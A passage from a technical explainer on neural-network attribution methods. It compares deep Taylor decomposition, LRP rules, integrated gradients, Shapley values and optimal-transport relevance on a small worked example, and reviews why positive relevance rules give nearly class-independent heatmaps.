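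A smooth activation function such as Softplus would remove the kinks. But each step of the decomposition differentiates the previous step's result, so a network with n layers would involve derivatives up to order n. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these higher-order derivatives would behave.

They also tested where the roots of the training-free method fall. Their network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten units each, with random weights and biases at or below zero. They drew 1,000 random inputs that gave an output above 0.1, calculated the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region have the same gradient, so the two gradients should match for every valid root.

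None of the four rules tested (LRP-0 and the γ-, w²- and z⁺-rules) produced only roots with the same gradient as the input. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots did. The share of valid roots may be lower still, since two separate regions can have the same gradient. For 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as at the input, so the step from root to input explains none of the output.

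The network was untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about networks used in practice. Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample, and they expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks.

For a one-layer network, the test is stricter than necessary. In the small network, the root (1, 0) for h₁ would fail the test because h₂ is off there, which changes the gradient of f. But the expansion is still exact, because the relevance of h₁ is its activation, which is linear from (2, 1) to (1, 0). This reasoning doesn't apply to deeper networks, where a neuron's relevance also depends on other neurons.

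### Constant roots and moving roots

When the input changes slightly, a root can stay fixed or move too. This matters because a hidden neuron's relevance depends on its root, and the next step has to differentiate that relevance.

If every root stays constant within a linear region, Sixt and Landgraf show that the decomposition reduces to

Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If the root is the origin and relevance is zero there, the method reduces to gradient × input. Working layer by layer then adds nothing to what a single gradient provides. This weakens the case for the method, which Montavon and colleagues introduced partly because gradients are noisy.

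At (2, 1) in the small network, the gradient is (3, 0), so the gradient term for x₂ is zero for any root. Within the region, the output approaches zero only near the corner at (1.17, −0.17), where both neurons are close to switching off. Roots close to this corner give heatmaps close to (2.5, 0).

However, the formula has a single root in the input space, while the deep Taylor rules use a separate root for each hidden neuron. If we hold the roots constant at (1, 0) for h₁ and (1.8, 1.1) for h₂, the heatmap at (2, 1) is (1.4, 1.1), the same as under the w²-rule. Each neuron's part is still its gradient times (input − root), but the sum no longer resembles the whole network's gradient. The equivalence with gradient × input therefore holds in fewer cases than it first appears.

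If the roots move with the input, the relevance passed to the layer below also depends on how fast they move, and the general theory doesn't specify this rate. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots, and the small network illustrates how.

The usual root for f = h₁ + h₂ is (0, 0), which gives the hidden neurons relevances of 2 and 0.5. We can replace it with the moving root (δ, −δ), where

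δ = (1 + 2h₂ − h₁) / 3

The two coordinates always add up to zero, so this is a root of f for every input. At (2, 1), δ is zero and the relevances are still 2 and 0.5. But their formulas have changed. While both neurons are active, δ equals x₁ − x₂ − 1, so

R₁ = h₁ − δ = 2x₂

R₂ = h₂ + δ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3.5

We can decompose R₁ at the root (2, 0), which gives x₂ a score of 2, and R₂ at the root (2, 1.25), which gives x₂ another 0.5. Both roots lie in the same linear region as (2, 1), so they meet Sixt and Landgraf's requirement. The resulting heatmap, (0, 2.5), is consistent in the 2015 sense, but it assigns the entire output to x₂, the one input with no net effect on it.

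Montavon and colleagues would not accept this construction, because the root has a negative coordinate whenever δ isn't zero. The only root they allow for f is (0, 0), which is fixed. Sixt and Landgraf reply that staying inside the domain is only a recommendation. Their result therefore applies to the general recursive Taylor expansion, and it is still unclear how much freedom remains when roots must stay inside the domain.

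### Input domains and layer types as a guide

In the 2015 paper, the choice of rule depends on the input domain, the range of values that the inputs can take. This is the main argument against calling the choice arbitrary.

Suppose that in the small network both inputs range from 0 to 2, every root must lie in that range, and no score may be negative. The allowed roots for h₁ then run from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and it can pass on any scores from (2, 0) to (1, 1). For h₂, the allowed roots run from (1.75, 1) to (2, 1.5), and it can pass on any scores from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). The possible heatmaps therefore range from (2.5, 0) to (1, 1.5). Restricting the roots to the domain excludes the extreme heatmap (0, 2.5), but x₂ can still get any share of the total from 0 to 60%.

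Requiring the nearest allowed root would leave only one choice of root, because a single neuron with bounded inputs has only one nearest allowed root. At (2, 1), that root is (1.4, 1.1). But it can be difficult to find, so Montavon and colleagues dropped this requirement in the z-rules to get a fast formula.

Choosing the nearest root would not be neutral either, because distance depends on the units of the inputs. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, its value doubles and its weight halves, so the network computes the same output. The w²-rule then splits the relevance of h₁ into 1.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 1. The z⁺-rule still gives 1.33 and 0.67 because it uses only the products of inputs and weights.

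Later work added the type of layer as a criterion. A 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues, discussed by Sixt and Landgraf, recommends combining LRP-0, the ε-rule and the γ-rule in one network. It bases this on properties such as the entanglement of activations, spurious variations and the spreading of relevance, which Sixt and Landgraf consider rather vague. The overview also advises users to ask people "what kind of explanation is most understandable". This is sensible advice for a practitioner, but two users who follow it may get different heatmaps for the same prediction.

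Researchers continue to develop new rules within the framework. *AttnLRP* (2024) derives some for attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions, and reports better results than earlier methods. Good results can be a reason to prefer a rule, but they are not evidence that it is the only rule the Taylor derivation allows, since the same steps lead to other rules when other roots are chosen.

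### Integrated gradients

Another way to make a heatmap unique is to list conditions it must satisfy and prove that only one method meets them all. Sixt and Landgraf point out that only the Shapley value satisfies a certain set of four axioms, while deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result. The best-known candidate among gradient-based methods is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017.

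The method compares the input x with a baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

Rᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the small network, take (0, 0) as the baseline. The line to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α), with α running from 0 to 1. The neuron h₁ switches on at α = 1/3 and is active for two thirds of the way, and h₂ switches on at α = 5/6 and is active for only the last sixth. The derivatives with respect to x₁ are 1 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, and those with respect to x₂ are 1 and −1. This gives

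R₁ = 2 · (2/3 · 1 + 1/6 · 2) = 2

R₂ = 1 · (2/3 · 1 − 1/6 · 1) = 0.5

The scores add up to 2.5. In general they add up to f(x) − f(x′), because integrating the slope along a line gives the total change in f. Integrating also solves Taylor decomposition's problem with crossing into other linear regions, because the average includes the gradient of every region along the line.

The z-rule also gives the heatmap (2, 0.5), because the two methods agree in any one-layer network with biases at or below zero. In such a network, a neuron is active on the last part of the line from the origin, and this part's fraction of the line is the neuron's activation divided by the sum of its contributions. Multiplying this fraction by each contribution gives the z-rule. The two methods generally differ in deeper networks, but in the one-layer case the axiomatic approach supports the one deep Taylor rule from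 the earlier comparison that doesn't guarantee positive scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by several axioms. Besides completeness and the two sensitivity axioms, they include:

- Linearity. The heatmap of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their heatmaps.
- Symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the inputs have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.
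- Implementation invariance. Two networks that compute the same function get the same heatmap.

Implementation invariance is the property that the layer-by-layer rules generally lack. For non-negative inputs, we can replace h₂ with max(0, u − v − 2.5), where u = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and v = max(0, 2x₂), without changing any output. The z⁺-rule originally sent all of the 0.5 from h₂ to x₁. After the replacement, it sends the 0.5 to u, which passes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, so the heatmap changes from (1.83, 0.67) to (1.73, 0.77). Integrated gradients gives (2, 0.5) in both cases.

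### What the uniqueness proofs assume

Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from economics about dividing a joint cost to conclude that only path methods satisfy most of the axioms. A path method integrates the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

Sixt and Landgraf cite a 2022 paper in which Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found flaws in this argument. The theorem from economics deals with costs that never fall as quantities rise, but the output of a neural network can fall when an input increases. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the proof by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards x, whichever route they take, then no score may be negative. This is much weaker than the positivity in the 2015 definition, which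 applies to every function.

Even with this axiom, symmetry does not guarantee a straight-line path, because an average over several paths can also be symmetric. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is such an average. It switches the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over all orders. In the small network, f(2, 0) is 2.5 and f(0, 1) is 0. In either order, switching x₁ raises the output by 2.5 and switching x₂ leaves it unchanged, so the Shapley value is (2.5, 0). Integrated gradients gives (2, 0.5) with the same baseline.

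A proof of uniqueness thus needs a further condition to exclude such averages. One candidate is proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs if the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The neuron h₁ depends only on x₁ + x₂, so proportionality would split its activation of 2 into 1.33 and 0.67. Integrated gradients does this, but the Shapley value gives 1.5 and 0.5. In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published several alternative sets of axioms that characterise integrated gradients.

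These proofs take the baseline as given. If we use (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the output at the baseline is still zero, but integrated gradients now gives (2.5, 0), because x₂ equals its baseline value and so must score zero. The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey list several in common use, including all zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

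The gradient must also exist along almost the whole path. For f = max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink, so the heatmap could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or anything in between. Software returns one of these according to its convention for ties.

### Relevance as an optimisation problem

A more recent approach describes the heatmap as the solution to an optimization problem. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) treat relevance as a flow along a network's connections. The total flow into the explained output equals f(x), and every hidden neuron passes on exactly as much as it receives. They count biases as inputs with a constant value of 1, so biases can receive relevance too.

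Many flows meet these conditions. To choose among them, Gibaru and Nyiri assign each connection a reference value computed from the forward pass. At each neuron, they use relative entropy to compare the proportions in which the flow divides with the proportions of the reference values. Relative entropy is zero when the two sets of proportions are identical and positive otherwise.

They prove that exactly one conservative flow has zero relative entropy to the reference, provided that the reference values entering each neuron don't add up to zero. Different references give different LRP rules:

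- The contributions zᵢⱼ, with their signs, give LRP-0.
- The positive parts of the contributions give the z⁺-rule.
- A weighted mixture of the positive and negative parts gives the αβ-rule.

References with negative values need an additional condition. Suppose a neuron has to pass on a relevance of 1 in the proportions 2 and −1. Relative entropy computed only from absolute values would give the flow (2/3, 1/3) a score of −log 3, which is better than the correct flow's score of 0. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore rescale the absolute values to sum to 1 and require the signs of the flow to either all match those of the reference or all be opposite.

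The result is correct, but it involves less optimisation than the description suggests. The minimum is always zero, so matching the reference never conflicts with conserving relevance. We can start at the output and divide each neuron's relevance in the given proportions. Given the reference, uniqueness follows almost immediately.

Gibaru and Nyiri state that the theorem doesn't select a canonical reference or guarantee faithfulness. The small network shows that the theorem rules out little. If both inputs have the same reference value at each hidden neuron and the biases have a reference value of zero, h₁ passes on (1, 1) and h₂ passes on (0.25, 0.25). The result is (1.25, 1.25), the evenly spread heatmap that Montavon and colleagues used as an example of a useless explanation. It is the unique zero-entropy solution for this reference. Any conservative flow that gives every neuron some relevance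 is the unique solution when the flow itself is the reference. Sixt and Landgraf found something similar for root points.

The theorem does exclude flows that aren't conservative, and the αβ-rule can produce such flows. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with no negative contributions has nothing to subtract, so it passes on twice the relevance it received. In an example by Gibaru and Nyiri, the output is 6 but the scores of the inputs and biases add up to 18. Their corrected rule uses only the positive contributions at such neurons, which restores the total to 6.

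### Sinkhorn relevance propagation

The same paper introduces Sinkhorn relevance propagation, a rule that involves real optimisation. It compares the amount of flow on every connection with its reference value, rather than comparing proportions at each neuron. The reference usually isn't conservative, so a conservative flow must differ from it somewhere. The rule finds the conservative flow with the smallest total difference, again measured by relative entropy.

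For a non-negative reference ρ, the solution has the form

flow from u to v = ρᵤᵥ · φᵥ / φᵤ

Here u is the lower neuron and v the upper one. Each neuron has one positive factor φ, which is 1 for the inputs. The other factors generally have no closed formula, but they can be found by adjusting them one at a time in repeated sweeps. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the solution is unique and that the sweeps converge to it.

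They illustrate the difference with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and an output of 5. The reference values are 1 and 1 on the lower connections and 4 and 1 on the upper ones. LRP divides the output using only the upper layer, so it sends 4 through the first hidden neuron. The Sinkhorn rule balances both layers and sends 3.33 through it.

With the positive contributions as its reference, the Sinkhorn rule gives (1.97, 0.53) on the small network, compared with (1.83, 0.67) for the z⁺-rule. The Sinkhorn rule sends 0.92 through h₂, although the activation of h₂ is only 0.5, because h₂ receives a large positive contribution of 4 from x₁. The bias of h₂ and the negative contribution from x₂ cancel most of that contribution.

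However, the solution depends on the scale of the hidden neurons, as Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge. If we multiply the activation of h₂ by 9 and divide its outgoing weight by 9, the network computes the same function. The z⁺-rule gives the same heatmap as before, but the Sinkhorn heatmap changes to (2.19, 0.31). A ReLU network contains many such arbitrary scales, and nothing in training particularly favours scales that suit the explanation. The optimisation problem therefore has a unique solution for each parameterisation of the network, but different parameterisations of the same function can have different solutions.

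### Where the free choice ends up

All of these approaches give a unique answer after somebody has chosen something else. The following table shows the results at (2, 1) for f = h₁ + h₂:

| Method | Chosen in advance | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor, w²-rule | nearest root for each neuron | (1.4, 1.1) |
| Deep Taylor, z⁺-rule | root found by lowering the inputs with positive weights | (1.83, 0.67) |
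| Integrated gradients | baseline (0, 0), straight path | (2, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | baseline (0, 1), straight path | (2.5, 0) |
| Shapley value | baseline (0, 0), average over all orders | (2.5, 0) |
| Zero-entropy flow | equal reference values for both inputs | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Sinkhorn propagation | positive contributions as the reference | (1.97, 0.53) |

Every heatmap in the table adds up to 2.5 and has no negative score, so consistency can't decide between them.

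Sarpong and Commey organise their survey around choices of this kind. They identify five:

- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP methods depend on it.
- The reference is what we compare the input with, such as the baseline of integrated gradients.
- The path is the route from the reference to the input.
- The perturbation distribution defines which changed inputs count as close to the original. It matters for methods that alter the input and observe the output, such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the results.
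- The conservation rule determines what quantity a method passes backwards through the network, as in LRP.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature-attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct, because the real question is which axioms one prefers.

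The choice of baseline is easier to defend than the choice of roots in deep Taylor decomposition. A baseline is a single point in the input space, so people who know the data can look at it and judge whether it is a sensible comparison. They can see, for example, that a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, so it would be a poor choice for a network that has to recognise black cats. Deep Taylor decomposition needs a root for every active neuron in every layer, which is too many for any user to inspect.

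Integrated gradients also has the advantage that its heatmap doesn't depend on how the function is written. But it doesn't guarantee positive scores, and it needs many gradient evaluations instead of one backward pass.

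## Why positive heatmaps can ignore the class being explained

An image classifier has one output per class, so a heatmap has to explain one particular output. If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for "zebra" should differ from the heatmap for "elephant", but the z⁺-rule often produces nearly the same heatmap for both.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested the rule on three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule above it. The heatmaps for an image's three most probable classes looked almost identical, and so did a heatmap for ten random classes. When VGG16 classified photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the heatmap for either class marked both animals.

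The 2015 experiments by Montavon and colleagues were unlikely to reveal this because their digit networks had only one output and most of their photographs showed only one kind of object.

The small network shows how the problem starts. We keep f = h₁ + h₂ and add an output for a second class:

g = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

At (2, 1), g is 1.5, and near that point it equals −x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5. Raising x₁ therefore lowers g, and raising x₂ increases it. For f, x₁ was the input that raised the output and x₂ had no net effect. The two classes depend on the inputs in very different ways, but the z⁺-rule gives them similar heatmaps:

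| Rule | Heatmap for f | Share of x₁ | Heatmap for g | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | (1.83, 0.67) | 73% | (1, 0.5) | 67% |
| z | (2, 0.5) | 80% | (0.67, 0.83) | 44% |

The neuron h₂ is evidence against g. The z⁺-rule ignores its negative weight and gives all the relevance to h₁. The z-rule gives h₂ a relevance of −0.5, which reduces the relevance of x₁ further down. Both rules conserve total relevance here, at 2.5 for f and 1.5 for g.

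### How the difference between classes shrinks

With more layers, the two heatmaps become even more alike. To see why, we can write each step of the z⁺-rule as a matrix multiplication. Column j contains the shares that neuron j passes to the neurons below it. Conservation means each column adds up to 1, and positivity means no entry is negative.

These matrices depend on the image, because the shares depend on the activations, but they don't depend on the class we want to explain. The class only determines the relevances at the top, which are then multiplied by the same matrices for every class.

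Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference in the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.25 |
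| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.125 |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) | 0.001 |

Each layer halves the difference, so about 0.1% remains after ten layers. If the outputs for the two classes were 12 and 3 instead of 1 and 1, the heatmaps would be about (7.2, 4.8) and (1.8, 1.2). Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which would make these two look the same.

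The factor of one half comes from the overlap between the columns. Both neurons send at least 0.3 of their relevance to the first neuron below and at least 0.2 to the second, so half of the relevance goes to the same places for both classes. In a larger layer, the difference between two starting vectors with the same total shrinks by at least a fraction equal to the smallest overlap between any two columns.

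Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved a general version of this in *When Explanations Lie*. If a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 as more of them are multiplied together. All the columns of a rank-1 matrix are multiples of a single vector c, so multiplying it by any starting vector gives a multiple of c.

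The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only produce mixtures of those columns, and these lie inside the cone. Repeated multiplication therefore narrows the cone until only one direction is left. The theorem has to exclude non-negative columns at right angles to each other because they have no non-zero entries in the same position.

Real networks have finitely many layers, and their matrices don't approach a limit, so we can't use the theorem to predict how similar two heatmaps will be in practice. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The columns of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast and were equal up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the convergence only a little.

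Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each convolutional neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below. Relevance from neurons at opposite ends of the image mixes only after enough layers for their patches to overlap. The details at each position can therefore become independent of the class while the rough distribution of relevance across the image still depends on it.

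### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested a range of methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The small network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They ran three tests using 200 validation images.

The random logit test compares the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. A logit is the score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The test measures how similar the two heatmaps are with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the z⁺-rule and the other methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. In one example on VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371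 in L1 norm after rescaling to between 0 and 1.

The layer randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The heatmaps of the converging methods stayed almost the same even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of every score, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original heatmap with the inverted one and kept the higher SSIM.

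The **cosine similarity convergence** test keeps the network's weights but replaces the relevances in an upper layer with two random vectors. It passes both vectors down and measures the cosine similarity between the results at every layer. A similarity of 1 means that the results point in the same direction, so the starting vector no longer matters. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged to at least 0.99, although LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the z⁺-rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

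The last result shows that the effect doesn't need a very deep network. It also directly measures how much the upper layers can influence the heatmap, so it avoids questions about which class should have which heatmap.

Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of the heatmaps to two kinds of information from the forward pass: which ReLU neurons are active and which neuron has the largest activation in each max-pooling group. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because LRP-0 uses the same information, yet its heatmaps depend on the class.

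The problem does not affect every use of heatmaps. Sixt and colleagues give the example of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Local details are enough to predict the disease, and a scan of an affected brain contains little conflicting evidence, so a heatmap of those details could be useful even if it ignored the upper layers. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know why the network chose one diagnosis over another.

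### Why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT escape

LRP-0, which is equivalent to gradient × input, uses matrices that contain negative entries. Multiplying by these matrices can move a vector out of the cone, so the heatmaps for different classes remain different.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares every activation with its value for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It then propagates the differences down through the network. DeepLIFT keeps separate positive and negative scores for each neuron, but its rule for linear layers lets them influence each other. For a neuron whose activation is above its reference value, the positive score is

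(positive weights × positive scores above) + (negative weights × negative scores above)

A negative score in one layer can therefore become a positive score in the layer below. Sixt and colleagues removed the second term, and the corresponding term for negative scores, to see whether this mixing was why DeepLIFT passed their tests. The modified method converged as the theory predicts. On ResNet-50, rounding problems made the measurement unreliable in the first layers, but the result is still good evidence because the two versions differ only in how they treat signs.

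In terms of the 2015 definition of consistency, the ban on negative relevance causes the problem, and conservation does not. We can check this with two-neuron matrices:

- **Positive but not conservative.** If we double the first column of the earlier matrix, the columns are (1.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The total now changes from layer to layer, but both classes still approach the same proportions, about 72% and 28%. They do so even faster than before.
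- **Conservative but not positive.** If the columns are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each still adds up to 1, but the difference between the classes doubles in every layer.

Non-negative columns that add up to 1 cannot increase the difference, and any overlap reduces it. Negative entries remove this limit, but they don't guarantee that the difference persists. With columns (1.1, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), for example, each layer still removes 40% of the difference, and both classes approach (1.25, −0.25). In tests on real networks by Sixt and colleagues, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, even though it produces negative relevance.

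Negative relevance can also make heatmaps unstable. In the example where the difference doubles, the first class has a heatmap of (512.5, −511.5) after ten layers. The scores still add up to 1, but only because two large numbers nearly cancel, so a small change in the matrices could alter them drastically. Sixt and colleagues saw a milder form of this on VGG-16, where LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less but gave noisier heatmaps. A positive rule suppresses noise partly by averaging over many neurons, but this averaging also removes the information about the class.

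### Composite rules

One response is to use the z⁺-rule only in some layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, tested the already common practice of using LRP-0 or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. The layers nearest the input can use a "flat" rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs.

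Several of LRP's developers contributed to this work and acknowledge that using the αβ-rule throughout the network marks much the same areas for every class. In a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, this uniform approach highlighted the same areas for both classes, while the composite rules distinguished the two animals.

To measure this on a large scale, Kohlbrenner and colleagues calculated how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the object and adjusted for the size of the box. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1 on this measure, and higher is better:

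| Method | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-rule throughout (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Composite (α = 1, no flat rule) | 2.66 | 1.70 |

The composite rule helps most on Pascal VOC, whose images often contain objects of several classes. Each ImageNet image is labeled with only one class, so a heatmap that marks every object can still do well. The networks also differ, which makes the datasets harder to compare. LRP-0 does worse on the deeper VGG-16, probably because of noisy gradients.

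Before relying on the bounding boxes, Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked that the networks used what was inside them. Covering the object lowered the score for its class more than covering the background did. The measure still ignores negative relevance, so a method can mark a cat as evidence against "dog" without being penalised. This is reasonable if the aim is to find supporting evidence, but it favours methods that allow negative relevance.

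Sixt and colleagues found that composite rules only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers, then began to converge in the layers that used the αβ-rule. Randomising the weights changed the heatmap mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker, while the fine structure within each area stayed the same.

Sixt and Landgraf describe this as scaling a fixed heatmap on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can scale 64 areas of the heatmap but can't change which details are highlighted within them. This is enough to separate a dog from a cat sitting next to it, but would not show which markings on one animal support "tiger cat" and which support "Persian cat".

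ResNet-50 benefits less from composite rules. It averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so every position in the last convolutional layer starts with the same relevance vector. The last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix information from the whole image. In the tests by Sixt and colleagues, its composite heatmaps still converged globally.

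### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues took a different approach, which they call contrastive LRP. They compute one heatmap R for the class and another, R′, for its opposite, such as "not a zebra". They then subtract the second from the first and set negative scores to zero:

max(0, R − R′)

They tried two ways of representing the opposite of the zebra class: spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes, and reversing the signs of the weights leading to the zebra output. Both separated zebras from elephants, even in pictures of mixed herds.

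In the two-neuron example, the heatmaps for the two classes after ten layers are (0.6004, 0.3996) and (0.5994, 0.4006). Subtracting the second from the first and setting negative values to zero leaves (0.001, 0). After rescaling, this looks decisive because the first neuron has all the relevance, but 99.9% of the original relevance has cancelled out. The heatmap is therefore no longer conservative, and the remaining relevance depends on a difference that halves with each further layer. If the original heatmaps had converged completely, the subtraction would only show rounding errors.

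For this reason, Sixt and colleagues argue that contrastive LRP makes the remaining class information visible but does not resolve the convergence. They make the same objection to contrastive excitation backpropagation, which subtracts relevance in the last fully connected layer and uses positive matrices below it. They expect that the class information would disappear again if there were more fully connected layers below that one.

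Gu and colleagues also tested their method by covering a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel and measuring how far the output for the correct class fell. On VGG16, the output fell by 0.371 with ordinary LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. The difference was larger on AlexNet, where the output fell by 0.162 with ordinary LRP and by 0.209 and 0.203 with the contrastive versions.

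Guided backpropagation, which passes gradients down but removes negative values at every ReLU, had the highest value on VGG16, 0.448. Its heatmaps are among those that stay nearly the same when a random class is explained instead. A method can therefore do well on this test without being specific to the class, because on an image with one main object it only needs to find a spot that matters to the network.

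### Finding the right object for any answer

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark seemed to contradict this argument. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects, paired with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" They trained a relation network, which compares pairs of positions in the image, to answer them. Because they had generated the pictures, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the object each question was about.

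The network correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about a single object. For these correct answers, Arras and colleagues measured what fraction of the relevance fell on the object. The z⁺-rule with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer had the highest average, 0.85. Integrated gradients averaged 0.71, guided backpropagation 0.58 and gradient × input 0.43. Composite rules were no better than the uniform z⁺-rule here, and using the ε-rule in all the fully connected layers made the results worse.

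Arras and colleagues tuned the methods on the same questions, so these figures are the best each method could achieve. Even so, a heatmap that ignored the question could not have put 85% of its relevance on the right object. In the later journal version, Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence described by Sixt and colleagues might mainly affect networks with very many layers.

But they had only computed heatmaps for the answer that the network gave. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with their own relation network, which had an accuracy of 93.47%, and compared 1,000 heatmaps under two changes. When they asked for the heatmap of a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", the heatmap did not visibly change. When they kept the correct answer but changed the question, the heatmap highlighted different objects.

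The network's design explains how both results can be true. The network forms 4,096 pairs from the 8 × 8 positions in its last convolutional layer and attaches a representation of the question to each pair, so the question affects the activations before the fully connected layers begin. Since the shares in the z⁺-rule depend on activations, the question also changes the matrices that carry relevance down to the pixels. The answer only determines where the relevance starts at the top, and the layers below erase most of the difference between starting points.

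An unchanged heatmap isn't always wrong in this setting. The evidence for "sphere" and the evidence against "cube" lie on the same object, so both heatmaps should highlight it. But they should differ in the details, since a curved outline supports one answer and counts against the other. The CLEVR-XAI score can't be used to check this because it only measures how much relevance falls on the object as a whole.

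Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained only the last layers of a trained network for a new task, the z⁺ heatmaps would stay the same. They would still look convincing but would not reflect anything the network had newly learned.

### What randomisation tests can measure

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) defends LRP by criticising the layer-randomisation test. Several of LRP's developers are in the group that wrote it. They noticed that guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly on this test but clearly outperform gradient-based methods on tests that cover important parts of the image. They offer two explanations for this difference.

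The first is that the test rewards noise. For two heatmaps A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated random noise, the covariance is about zero and the SSIM is very low. A method that returned new random scores every time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps the methods that use them.

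The second explanation is that randomising the upper layers changes a network less than one might think. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make it relevant, whether its weights are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that random weights give a group of weak activations more influence than a group of strong ones. The probability is at most about 3% if the two groups are the same size and the strong activations are at least ten times as large.

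Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that hardly changed was correct.

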